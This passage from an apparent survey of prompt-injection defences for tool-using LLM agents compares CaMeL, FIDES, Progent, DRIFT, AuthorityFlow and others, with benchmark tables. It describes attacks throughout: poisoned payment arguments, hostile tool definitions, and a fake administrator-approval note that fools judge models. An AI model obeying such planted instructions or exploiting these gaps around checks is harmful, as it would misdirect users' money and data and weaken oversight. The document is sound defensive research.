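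This defence offers a weaker kind of security than Jacob and colleagues' types, because the model that extracts the fields reads the attacker's text and relies only on a prompt instruction to keep to the format. Yu and colleagues tested three fixed attack templates but did not test an attacker who wrote text specifically to fool the parser.

They also describe an attack that their defence misses. A user asks the agent to pay Doctor John, and a planted line gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The defence misses this because the address has the right format and the agent calls the tool that the user wanted.

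### The right tool with the wrong values

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, use the term "parameter poisoning" for attacks in which the agent makes the call the user wanted, but with an argument the attacker chose. AutoDojo's attacks do the same. Checking the argument's type doesn't help, because when the user is paying a supplier, the attacker's account number is as valid as the supplier's.

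The FactAuthBench benchmark contains 144 pairs of cases in AgentDojo's simulated accounts. Both cases in a pair have the same user request, but only one contains the attacker's text. The attacker can write things like reviews, email bodies and transaction notes, but cannot change protected records such as a saved payee. An attack succeeds if the attacker's value appears in a call that the agent executes. The table gives selected results, including those for IPIGuard, which plans a graph of tool calls before the agent reads any tool output.

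| Defence | ASR, Qwen3.6-27B | Utility without attack | ASR, GPT-4o | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 90.3% | 57.6% | 81.9% |
| MELON | 79.2% | 86.8% | 43.1% | 79.2% |
| Prompt sandwich | 72.2% | 91.7% | 52.1% | 83.3% |
| IPIGuard | 47.9% | 70.8% | 67.4% | 81.9% |
| DRIFT | 39.6% | 86.1% | 37.5% | 79.9% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.0% | 82.6% | 5.6% | 73.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.7% | 43.8% | 2.1% | 39.6% |

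MELON looks for suspicious tool calls, and these poisoned-argument attacks produce none. In the VIGIL study, which used a different model, it stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's ordinary attacks. Qwen3.6-27B with a prompt sandwich also did much better against ordinary attacks in the SecOPD study than against these. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo therefore gives little assurance that a defence will stop poisoned arguments.

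AuthorityFlow, Wang and colleagues' own defence, uses the tool definitions and the user's request to decide which parts of a tool's output may determine which facts. It fixes these decisions before it examines the arguments of a proposed tool call. If the user asks to "pay the December bill", for example, it might let the saved payee record determine the account, but not the supplier's note. A language model then traces each argument to the text that supports it. The call runs only if the text actually supports the value and comes from a part of the output that may determine it.

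Wang and colleagues removed these checks one at a time on Qwen3.6-27B. The ASR rose from 9.0% to 62.5% without the check on where a value came from, and to 28.5% without the check that the text supports the value. The quality of the checking model also matters. With Llama 3.3 70B in that role, the ASR was 24.3% and utility without attack fell to 62.5%.

Blocking a poisoned call can leave the user's task, such as paying a bill, unfinished. Under attack, the Qwen agent with AuthorityFlow completed only 27.1% of tasks, or 58.3% with an added step that repairs the argument. A first bill from a new supplier would be harder to handle, because the defence would have no saved record to compare it with and would have to trust the invoice or refuse the payment. The same team wrote the benchmark and the defence, so the result may overstate how well AuthorityFlow's way of separating trusted from untrusted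 fields works.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) applies a stricter test that needs no language model. It uses the schema to pick out the arguments that decide whom or what an action affects, such as recipients, amounts and file identifiers. Each must exactly match a value in the user's request, unless the user confirms it. No attack succeeded in 13,935 AgentDojo runs across 15 open models, most of them small. The request "Pay the December bill" states no recipient or amount, so CapLite would have to ask the user about both. The test does not cover dates or the wording of messages.

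Utility without attack averaged 28.1% with CapLite and 59.4% without a defence. The failures came more often from the small models planning the task badly, for instance by leaving out a necessary step, than from the exact-match rule. The rule's requests for confirmation account for only 8–12% of the failures, even though the experiment left all of them unanswered.

### Progent's permissions

Progent checks the tool's name as well as its arguments. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, define a policy as a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool under stated conditions. In a simplified version of their notation, a policy for the December bill might be:

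```
allow  get_invoice  when { month = "2026-12" }
forbid send_money   when { 500 < amount },  fallback: ask the user
allow  send_money   when { recipient = "Northside Energy" }
```

Before each call runs, a program applies any matching "forbid" rule, then any matching "allow" rule, and blocks a call that matches neither. With this policy, the agent can pay Northside Energy 184.20 but needs the user's approval to pay it 900. The program blocks a payment of 184.20 to anyone else. Because it is a conventional program, an injection cannot change how it applies the rules.

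People can write rules that apply to every task, such as the limit of 500. A language model writes the rest from the user's request and the tools' definitions, so a new tool needs no training examples. But this request doesn't name the supplier, so the model can write the last line only after the agent has read the invoice, which an attacker may have altered.

Progent therefore controls how a policy may change during a task. After a tool call, the model may propose a new policy, and a solver (a program that checks logical formulas) compares the calls that the two policies allow:

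```
allowed(new) ⊆ allowed(old):   apply the new policy automatically
otherwise:                     require approval
```

If the first policy left out `send_money`, adding it needs approval, and the approver may notice a strange account. But if the first policy allowed payments to anyone, restricting them to the account on the invoice only narrows the policy, so Progent applies the change automatically, even if an attacker supplied the account. Progent guarantees that permissions cannot grow without approval, but not that the remaining permissions are correct. Shi and colleagues say that attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs are outside Progent's scope.

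In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), an outside assessment of Progent, warns that updates based on hostile tool results may loosen the rules and that manual policies are easy to get wrong.

Policies are harder to write for a new connector because the model has only the tool's definition to work from. On the ASB benchmark, most of the attacks that got past Progent's generated policies used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell the two apart without knowing which tools to trust. Small models may also write poor policies for familiar tools. In Xu and colleagues' tests, attacks got past Progent policies on 14 of the 15 models.

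CapLite avoids generated policies by sorting tools with fixed lists of verbs. If the name and description of a tool both begin with a verb such as "get" or "search", the tool counts as read-only. If either begins with a verb such as "send" or "pay", CapLite treats the tool as able to change something. It blocks any tool that fits neither rule, so it could block a connector's `settle_invoice` tool if "settle" were missing from the lists. The experiments cover only AgentDojo's 74 tools, so they don't show how often this would happen with other connectors.

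### Rules about what a tool does

The word "get" in a tool's name doesn't prove that the tool only reads data. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, therefore collect evidence about a tool's behaviour and apply written rules to it. They start with the description, then record the tool's requests to the operating system, run it with simulated services, and finally analyse its source code. Software turns the findings into facts such as "this tool can use the network". One of their example rules is:

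```
deny(Tool) :-
    capability(Tool, shell_exec),
    network_access(Tool).
```

This means "deny a tool if it can run shell commands and has network access". The rules are declarative. They state the conditions for a decision, and a solver works out which decisions follow.

Ravindran and Deochake first tested whether ToolGuardian would admit the right tools. They used eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. They made the malicious ones by adding harmful behaviour to real open-source tools without changing the tools' descriptions.

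| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 50% |
| + operating-system requests | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 81% |
| + simulated runs | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 88% |
| + source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 81% |

The result from descriptions alone was poor because, by design, the malicious tools kept the descriptions of harmless ones. The accuracy figures count a tool as accepted even if ToolGuardian admits it only with restrictions. ToolGuardian never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions, whatever evidence it was given.

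The second test covered 20 scenarios in which an admitted tool tries to act during a task. Twelve involved a single call and eight several steps. In one of the multi-step scenarios, a database tool reads records and a GitHub tool then updates an outside project. Each tool is harmless on its own, but together they could leak the records, so the rules block the combination.

The rules gave the correct decision in all 20 scenarios, as did a conventional program and a language model given the same facts and full instructions. When Ravindran and Deochake removed the conventional program's checks on combinations of steps, the program got four of the eight multi-step scenarios wrong. This supports having explicit rules about combinations. The perfect scores are weaker evidence, because Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules and say the result shows only that the software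 implements those rules. They also consider prompt injection only when it leads to unsafe tool behaviour.

### When the schema is loose, wrong or hostile

These defences rely to different degrees on a schema that is accurate, specific and not the attacker's own work. Two kinds of tool put those assumptions under strain:

```
accounting_request(action: string, data: object)
run(command: string)
```

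The first is loosely typed and could fetch or pay an invoice, depending on what the agent puts in `action`. The second is a shell, which can run almost any program on the machine.

Both schemas can be accurate and still give little information. The schema for `run` shows that it takes a command, but not whether that command will list a folder or delete it. ToolGuardian can compare a tool's description with its observed behaviour, but a shell's behaviour depends on the next command, so a trial with harmless inputs reveals little about later use. If an outside company hosts the accounting tool, the agent's owner also cannot record the tool's operating-system requests or read its code.

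A lack of **specificity** causes problems for every use of the schema. A Progent rule for `run` has to match patterns in the text of the command. A rule that permits only a few exact commands is safe but leaves the shell nearly useless, while a looser pattern may allow a command that also does something else. If CapLite treated `command` as deciding what the action affects, it would require the user to have typed the exact command. If it treated `command` as free text, it would not check it. ToolGuardian rejected a harmless terminal tool after finding in its source code that it could run programs and capture the screen. Shell output is mostly free text, so restricting it to simple types would probably reduce utility as much as it did for the bug-fixing agent.

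A schema may describe its arguments well and still permit other arguments. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (2026) reports that every deployed schema in its sample accepts undeclared fields. A check limited to the declared fields would therefore not cover everything a call can contain.

With a new connector, the hardest assumption to meet is that the attacker did not write the schema, because whoever runs an MCP server writes its tool definitions. CapLite explicitly treats tool documentation as trusted, and Wang and colleagues assume that attackers cannot alter tool interfaces. Progent's model writes the first policy from the tool definitions, so a hostile definition could influence the policy before the agent has read any data. An attacker could also declare every argument as an unrestricted string, leaving the checks with almost nothing to enforce. A shell bundled with the agent's software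 is safer in this respect because the developer supplies its definition.

Jacob and colleagues' type restriction depends least on trust in the server, because the application's developer chooses the types. The developer must also write the permitted choices for each list, because if software copied them from a malicious server's schema, the attacker could put an instruction in one of the choices.

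## Privilege separation and information-flow control

In Jacob and colleagues' example of privilege separation, a quarantined model reads untrusted text and a privileged model acts. Information-flow control adds labels that record where data came from, so that a program can check them before the data influences an action. Neither method has to recognise an injection, so unfamiliar wording should make no difference. But both depend on correct labels and rules, which someone has to supply for every new connector.

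### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023) described the same split earlier in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, with ordinary software, called the controller, passing material between the two models.

When a tool returns an email, the controller stores it under a name such as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only the name. If the privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`, the controller gets one from the quarantined model, stores it as `$VAR2`, and shows it to the user when the privileged model instructs it to. The privileged model receives neither the email nor the summary. However, if the quarantined model only has to pick from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

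Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model.

The design also has a gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out two years later. Willison (2025) recounts their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model looks up the address, but an instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then chooses the correct tool and document but sends the document to the attacker.

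### CaMeL on the invoice task

CaMeL, the DeepMind researchers' own design, keeps the two models and tracks where every value came from. For "pay the December bill", it would work roughly like this:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool definitions, and writes the whole plan in a restricted form of Python. No tool has run yet, so the supplier's text cannot have influenced the plan.
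2. An interpreter, which is a conventional program, runs the plan line by line. It fetches the invoice and stores it where the privileged model can't read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the invoice and fills in the fields that the plan asks for.
4. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. They record the value's sources and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
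5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that allows or denies the call.

The plan from step 1 might be:

```
invoice = get_invoice(month="2026-12")
bill = query_quarantined_model(
    "Find the payee, the amount due and any payment reference in [invoice]",
    output_schema=Bill)
send_money(recipient=bill.payee, amount=bill.amount, reference=bill.reference)
```

A policy for the last line might be:

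```
if recipient came from the user's request:  allow
if recipient is one of the saved payees:    allow
otherwise:                                  deny, or ask the user
```

If the supplier's note contains an instruction to email the user's address book to a stranger, it may change the quarantined model's answer, but that model has no tools and its answer can only fill the three fields. The plan has no step that sends an email. If the note gives the attacker's account as the payee, the policy blocks the payment or requires the user's approval. But if the note names the wrong saved payee, the payment goes through.

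*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of such agents, proves that in a CaMeL-style planner, changing untrusted data cannot change any value that tests as trusted. A recipient's address that the quarantined model extracts from an email keeps its untrusted label, even if the address is correct.

CaMeL applies a policy only when the plan reaches the tool call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before any tool runs. Its software turns the plan into a finite set of states, and a model checker (a program that examines every possible path) tests it against rules. One example rule forbids `send_money` whenever the recipient or the amount is tainted, meaning derived from untrusted data. This rule would reject the December plan before the agent fetched the invoice. The software can return the reason for a rejection to the planner, which then writes another plan,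 but no new plan could send the money under this rule unless the user typed in the account and the amount.

### FIDES and labels that change during the task

CaMeL fixes its plan in advance, so it does poorly on requests such as "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", where the steps depend on what the list contains. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the planner decide step by step.

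In FIDES every piece of data carries an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (the set of people who may read it). Combining data combines the labels conservatively:

```
trusted data      + untrusted data     ->  untrusted
{Alex, Priya} may read + {Alex, Marco} may read  ->  {Alex} may read
```

The second line comes from an example in Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post on its developer site. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. In one, Priya previews the quarterly sales, and in another, Marco asks about them. Once the agent has read both, only Alex may read what it writes, so the software does not let it reply to Marco without asking. The labels prevent a leak here even though there is no attack.

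When a tool returns a field less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES replaces the field with a variable name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool unread, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or read it in full. Reading it in full marks the rest of the conversation as untrusted. Under two basic policies, the agent may take a consequential action only if it chose the action in a trusted context, and it may send data out only if all the recipients are entitled to read it.

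FIDES can also consider how much information an answer could carry. A yes-or-no answer holds one bit, so a policy may let an untrusted "yes" decide whether to create a calendar entry. This resembles Jacob and colleagues' restriction to simple types. Costa and colleagues did not test this feature in their experiments.

Three planners were tested on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The basic planner reads everything, while the variable-passing planner can pass hidden values along but not read them. The table shows utility without attacks, as an unweighted average over AgentDojo's four applications.

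| Planner | Successful attacks, no policy checks | With checks | Utility, no policy checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| Variable-passing | 0 | 0 | 46.5% | 45.9% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 60.6% | 50.0% |

The policy checks stop every attack whichever planner they are used with. They reduce utility less with FIDES, but an operator who moved from the unprotected agent to FIDES with checks would still lose about 34 points on this model. With o1, a model that reasons before answering, FIDES used its variables better and finished 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%. Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

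The zeros depend on how the experiment assigned labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targets it. This gives a clear baseline, but it guarantees that the labels cover the attacks, and no such list of targeted fields exists for a new connector. They also reviewed AgentDojo's scoring by hand and removed cases they considered harmless or wrongly scored, including some attacks that changed the wording of a text but not the agent's actions.

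Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that utility comparisons are unfair to such designs because benchmarks let ordinary agents act freely, whereas in real use those agents ask a person before most consequential actions. They therefore count how many approvals an agent needs. Even basic information-flow control cut approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, gives its planner the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Prudentia reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with existing designs, and without any approvals it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES.

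Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text rather than approve each action. For an email that lists ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten. But if the user endorses the email without noticing a planted eleventh task, that task becomes trusted too.

### Tool filtering, DRIFT and isolation

Tool filtering is a much simpler form of separation. The model picks the tools for the task before the agent reads any data, so an agent summarising emails has no tool for sending one. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this lowered GPT-4o's attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only read data while the attacks need to change something. In 17% of the test cases, the tools that the user needs are also enough for the attack. For example, an agent paying a bill has to keep `send_money`. In a long session, a planted instruction might also take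 effect later, when the user asks for something that requires the tool the attack needs.

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also restricts the sequence of calls and their arguments. Before the first tool call, a planning model lists the expected calls in order, with a checklist for each call's arguments. For the December bill, the list would contain `get_invoice` and then `send_money`, with the recipient and amount depending on the invoice.

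A validator compares each proposed call with the list. If a call isn't on it, a language model classifies the tool as read, write or execute, where "execute" means affecting an outside party. Read calls go ahead. For the others, a model judges whether the call fits the user's request, and if it doesn't, the agent asks the user. A third component, the isolator, looks for instructions in each tool result that conflict with the request and masks them before the result enters the agent's memory.

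The team added these components one at a time on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini:

| Components | Utility without attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan and checklists | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| + validator | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| + isolator | 57.3% | 1.4% |
| Isolator alone | 61.5% | 9.0% |

DRIFT's fixed constraints provide most of its security and account for most of the lost utility. The validator recovers much of that utility by letting a model make exceptions to the constraints, but this also lets some attacks through. The isolator then stops most of those attacks by recognising injections. DRIFT is therefore only partly a separation design, and the isolator, like a detector, may be less effective on unfamiliar text.

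The same study compared DRIFT with other designs under attack:

| Defence | ASR | Utility under attack | Tokens, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 48.3% | 1.0 |
| Tool filter | 7.6% | 50.4% | 0.6 |
| Progent | 9.4% | 45.6% | 3.2 |
| DRIFT | 1.4% | 50.9% | 2.9 |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 35.4% | 7.4 |

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks at comparable task performance. The table supports the claim about attacks but not the one about performance. GPT-4o-mini is a small model that may write poor plans, but Lin and colleagues also found a large performance loss with the much stronger Qwen3-max.

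Execution isolation separates tools from one another. *IsolateGPT* (2024) describes a system that runs each third-party app in its own environment, whereas an ordinary agent loads every app's description into one memory and lets the apps' data mix. Isolation is relevant to MCP because an invoice server's tool description can change how the agent uses a bank's payment tool. It gives less protection when the task requires moving data between apps, as paying an invoice does.

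### The argument, and what a new connector does to it

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the principle behind the stricter designs: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. For CaMeL, the argument that this holds has three premises:

1. The planner never reads untrusted data.
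2. Untrusted data reaches tool calls only as the values of arguments.
3. The policies judge those values correctly.

Injected text therefore cannot add an action to the plan or make a planned action serve the attacker. This argument doesn't depend on the wording, language or file format of the attack, so it should also hold for new attacks. It doesn't show that its premises hold for a new connector.

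**Tool definitions.** A planner cannot write a plan without reading the tool definitions, and whoever runs an MCP server writes them. The published threat models mostly assume this problem away:

| Design | What it trusts | Where the attacker can write |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, CaMeLoT | The user's request, the system prompt, some tools' outputs | Other tools' outputs |
| FIDES | The user's messages, the models, the system messages, the tool descriptions | Data that tools fetch from untrusted sources |
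| Prudentia | The user, the planning model, the tools' implementations | Data sources |
| DRIFT | Everything the planner reads before the first tool call | Tool responses |

If the server is hostile, the planner does read untrusted data, so the argument's first premise is false. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that poisoned tool descriptions can get past CaMeL. An operator who wants the guarantee has to vet a connector's definitions before the planner reads them, and again when they change.

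A policy can act on a value's source only if someone has labelled that source correctly. Microsoft's deployments show how much work this takes. The company's scheme for MCP puts labels in a metadata field alongside each tool result. GitHub extended its own MCP server to label issues and files from public repositories as "public" and "untrusted", and those from private repositories as "private" and "trusted". GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has an experimental setting that enforces policies based on these labels. The setting covers selected GitHub tools and no other MCP servers.

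Microsoft released a gateway for servers that supply no labels. It sits between the agent and the server. For each tool, someone has to specify the output format, write a function that carries labels from arguments to results, and write or choose a policy.

Microsoft also added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the framework treats a tool without a label as trusted and public. If a developer attached the invoice connector without a label, the supplier's note would count as trusted, and a payment tool set to refuse untrusted data would accept it. Microsoft lists this as a limitation and asks developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That default would be safer, but once the agent read an invoice, the rest of the run would be untrusted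 and every later payment would need approval, unless the developer explicitly dropped the text.

The server could label its own outputs, but a hostile one would label them as trusted. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that MCP require tags for a tool's capabilities, the sensitivity of its data and the trustworthiness of its output. According to the paper, such tags can be trusted mainly for in-house tools, and an open market would need trusted vendors or some form of certification. Even an honest server can mislabel data. GitHub's rule treats everything in a private repository as trusted, although an employee may have pasted in an email from a customer.

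**Side effects.** A policy also has to specify which tool calls are consequential. Where nobody has written a policy, Microsoft suggests using MCP's annotations. The software could allow a tool that its server marks as read-only and closed to the outside world, and ask the user about one marked destructive. Those annotations come from the server too. DRIFT instead has a language model classify the tools, which avoids trusting the annotations but depends on accurate tool names and descriptions.

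A tool correctly labelled "read" can still leak data. For example, a tool that fetches web pages does not alter the user's data, but the address it requests can contain stolen information. DRIFT's validator approves unplanned read calls automatically, so it could let such a request through if the isolator had missed the injected instruction that caused it.

### What remains possible

Even when all three premises hold, an attacker can supply a false value that the policy accepts, such as the wrong saved payee or an inflated amount. Stricter policies reduce this risk but also lower utility, as CaMeL's results against poisoned arguments showed.

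The quarantined model can also be wrong about what it reads. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. One email contains an instruction to write an empty summary. The agent calls the right tools with the right recipient and every check passes, but the colleague receives nothing useful. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a hotel listing that makes a model recommend that hotel every time. A policy could require the summary itself to be trusted, but then the agent could never send a summary of an outsider's email.

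Some information can leak without any forbidden transfer. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers data passed directly but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools. If an agent fetches a certain web page only when the user's balance is low, the owner of the page learns something about the balance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) raises the same concern about timing, and adds that CaMeL treats the initial prompt as fully trusted. A user who pastes a stranger's text into the request therefore allows that text to shape the plan.

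The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain the policies, and may tire of approving actions. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that end users should have to think about such policies at all.

### Rules about combinations of capabilities

A simpler approach is to limit what an agent can do overall rather than track individual values. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes it fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this attack, however the instruction is worded.

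Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval. Willison's version concerns data theft, whereas Meta's third property also covers actions such as payments. The invoice agent has all three because it reads a supplier's text, can access a bank account and moves money. Its developer could remove the first property by accepting invoices only from verified suppliers, or limit the third by allowing payments only to saved payees or with the user's confirmation.

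These rules are easy to apply to a new connector because they need no training data and no plan. But the properties belong to the whole session, so a connector that is safe alone may add the one that was missing. Willison criticises MCP for encouraging people to mix connectors in this way. A single connector can also have all the properties, as GitHub's MCP server did when it could read public issues written by strangers, open private repositories, and publish pull requests.

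Applying Meta's rule also requires knowing which properties a connector has. External communication is easy to overlook, since loading an image or displaying a link can send data out. Meta suggests that tools could declare their own properties, but this again relies on the server's declarations being truthful. Meta also says the rule does not address lesser harms, such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

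Information-flow control can apply the same restriction more precisely, because it tracks what the agent has read, not just what it could read. Under Microsoft's policy for the GitHub server, an agent that has read both a public issue and a private file may not post publicly, but an agent that has worked only with public repositories is not interrupted.

### What a check can guarantee

All these designs place a check, or gate, in front of the agent's actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out mathematically what such a gate can achieve, which depends on whether it relies on exact facts or a fallible judge.

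The rule "never send one recipient more than a set amount in a day" needs only exact facts, because a program can add up the transfers. Given such facts, a gate can block every violation of a rule without blocking any permitted action if each violation becomes certain at a specific action and the gate can store enough information to detect it. A rule such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails the first condition. When the agent proposes the payment, the gate can't determine whether a confirmation will follow, and it can't take the money back later. CaMeLoT can check rules of this kind because it examines the whole plan in advance.

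The label checks in CaMeL and FIDES are exact in this sense, but they depend on the labels being correct. If a supplier's note is wrongly labelled "trusted", the checks will apply the rules for trusted data to it.

Other rules need a judge to interpret them. Enforcing "Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient" requires deciding what counts as personal data, and DRIFT's validator has to decide what the user intended. A judge that misses fewer violations generally blocks more legitimate actions. Ray proves that no combination of judges using the same information can do better than the best available trade-off between these two errors. Both misses and false alarms add up over a long task. If a judge independently misses 5% of violations and the agent attempts one at each of ten steps, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%.

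An operator can calibrate a judge by setting its threshold on known violations, which puts a mathematical limit on the average miss rate. The limit holds only if the violations that occur in use resemble those in the calibration set. A new connector may break that assumption, and an attacker can also break it. When Ray added a 16-token note about an administrator's prior approval, miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

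Calibration also needs enough examples. Ray scored 23 judges on AgentDojo's 97 user requests and 35 attack instructions. At a target miss rate of 5%, every judge's calibrated threshold blocked everything, probably because the sample was too small. Calibration used half of the 35 attacks, and with n examples the usual method cannot certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1), which is over 5% for 17 or 18 examples. At a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of legitimate requests. The test used bare instructions and no tool calls, so the rates would probably differ in a working agent.

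Another of Ray's experiments tested how well models judge tool calls without labels showing where the instruction came from. It paired identical calls, one instructed by the user and the other by a tool's output. A 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, a 3-billion-parameter model did so in 56.1%, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model did no better than chance. A program that reads correct labels would get every pair right.

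Ray also ran a small agent on 949 AgentDojo attack cases with judges gating its calls. The stricter gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls and lowered task completion from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lighter gate blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks. In a separate comparison of 389 matched cases, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate. Blocking a call changes what the agent tries next, so an operator can't predict a gate's effect on a new connector just by scoring recorded calls.

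## New tasks, larger tool sets and adaptive attackers

A defence that does well on AgentDojo can still fail for two reasons. The agent may face new tools, longer tasks and tool outputs that contain instructions it should follow. An attacker may also keep revising the attack until it succeeds, even if the agent's work stays the same. The AgentDyn benchmark mainly tests changes in the agent's environment, using a fixed attack. AutoDojo adds an attacker who adapts.

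### Tasks that no one can plan in advance

Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. Li and colleagues designed AgentDyn so that every task requires this and has the agent encounter at least one helpful third-party instruction along the way.

| Average per task | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available | 19.9 | 33.3 |
| Steps | 3.5 | 7.1 |
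| Applications involved | 1.4 | 3.2 |

AgentDyn has 60 user tasks in three suites (shopping, GitHub and daily life). Pairing each task with every attacker goal in its suite gives 560 attack cases. In one recurring situation, the bank emails the user a one-time code and holds a transfer of more than $500 until the agent enters it. If this happened after the user asked the agent to "pay the December bill", the agent would have to open the inbox, find the code and enter it. None of these steps follows from the user's request, and the bank's message is an instruction inside a tool output, as an injection would be.

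AgentDyn also returns web pages as HTML, where AgentDojo uses plain text, and it places web-page attacks where an outsider could plausibly put them, such as in an advertisement. The tools, the format and the position of the attack therefore all change at once, but the attack wording stays the same because Li and colleagues reused AgentDojo's usual template.

These are the results for GPT-4o, with Meta SecAlign as the one defence that comes with its own model:

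| Defence | Family | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Detector | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | System design | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | System design | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | System design | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
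| Meta SecAlign 70B | Model training | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

Most of the low attack success rates belong to agents that finish few tasks, and CaMeL's zero belongs to one that finishes none.

Meta SecAlign has the best balance, but its ASR rose from 1.9% on AgentDojo to 9.0% here. The training's contribution is unclear because Llama 3.3 70B, the model it started from, completed only 10.0% of the tasks, with an ASR of 11.9%. Training against injection seems unlikely to add 45 points of utility by itself, so the two models may have been run differently. The undefended ASR is also a poor baseline, because weaker models are often harder to attack.

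This benchmark is even less informative for small models, because they complete few of the tasks even without an attack. The 8-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign completed 5%, and the model of the same size trained in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) completed 10%.

### Why the defences failed

The bank's one-time code shows the problem with designs that plan ahead. The user's request didn't mention the code, so CaMeL's program has no step for fetching it. CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models. Tool filtering would remove the email tool before the task began, and it left GPT-4o with a utility of 8.3%. DRIFT completed more tasks because its validator can allow unplanned steps.

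Li and colleagues found that Progent had trouble with large numbers of tools because the model writing its policies often misjudged which ones a task would need. These mistakes accumulated over a long task until the policy blocked almost every useful tool.

PIGuard and ProtectAI v2 could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. With ProtectAI v2, GPT-4o completed no tasks even without an attack.

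Prompt Guard 2 let the helpful instructions through, but whenever it detected an attack, the software discarded the entire tool output, including information the task needed. In the AutoDojo study, Ma and colleagues ran the same detector on AgentDyn but deleted only the sentences it flagged. With GPT-4o-mini and the same attack template, utility under attack was 37.3%, compared with 13.7% in Li and colleagues' test, and the ASR was 45.9%, compared with 28.5%. Some of the utility lost in published detector tests therefore comes from what the software does after an alarm, and removing less of the output lets more attacks through.

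### Newer models, weak attacks and no questions

Li and colleagues used older models in their main comparison because newer ones have probably been trained on this attack template. In their appendix, which tests some newer models, the attack success rate without a defence was 5.0% for GPT-5.1, 0.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4% for GPT-5-mini. Adapting the attacks by hand to each scenario raised these rates only to 5.6%, 3.0% and 2.1%. The team acknowledges that its attacks are weak against such models and describes AgentDyn as mainly a test of utility.

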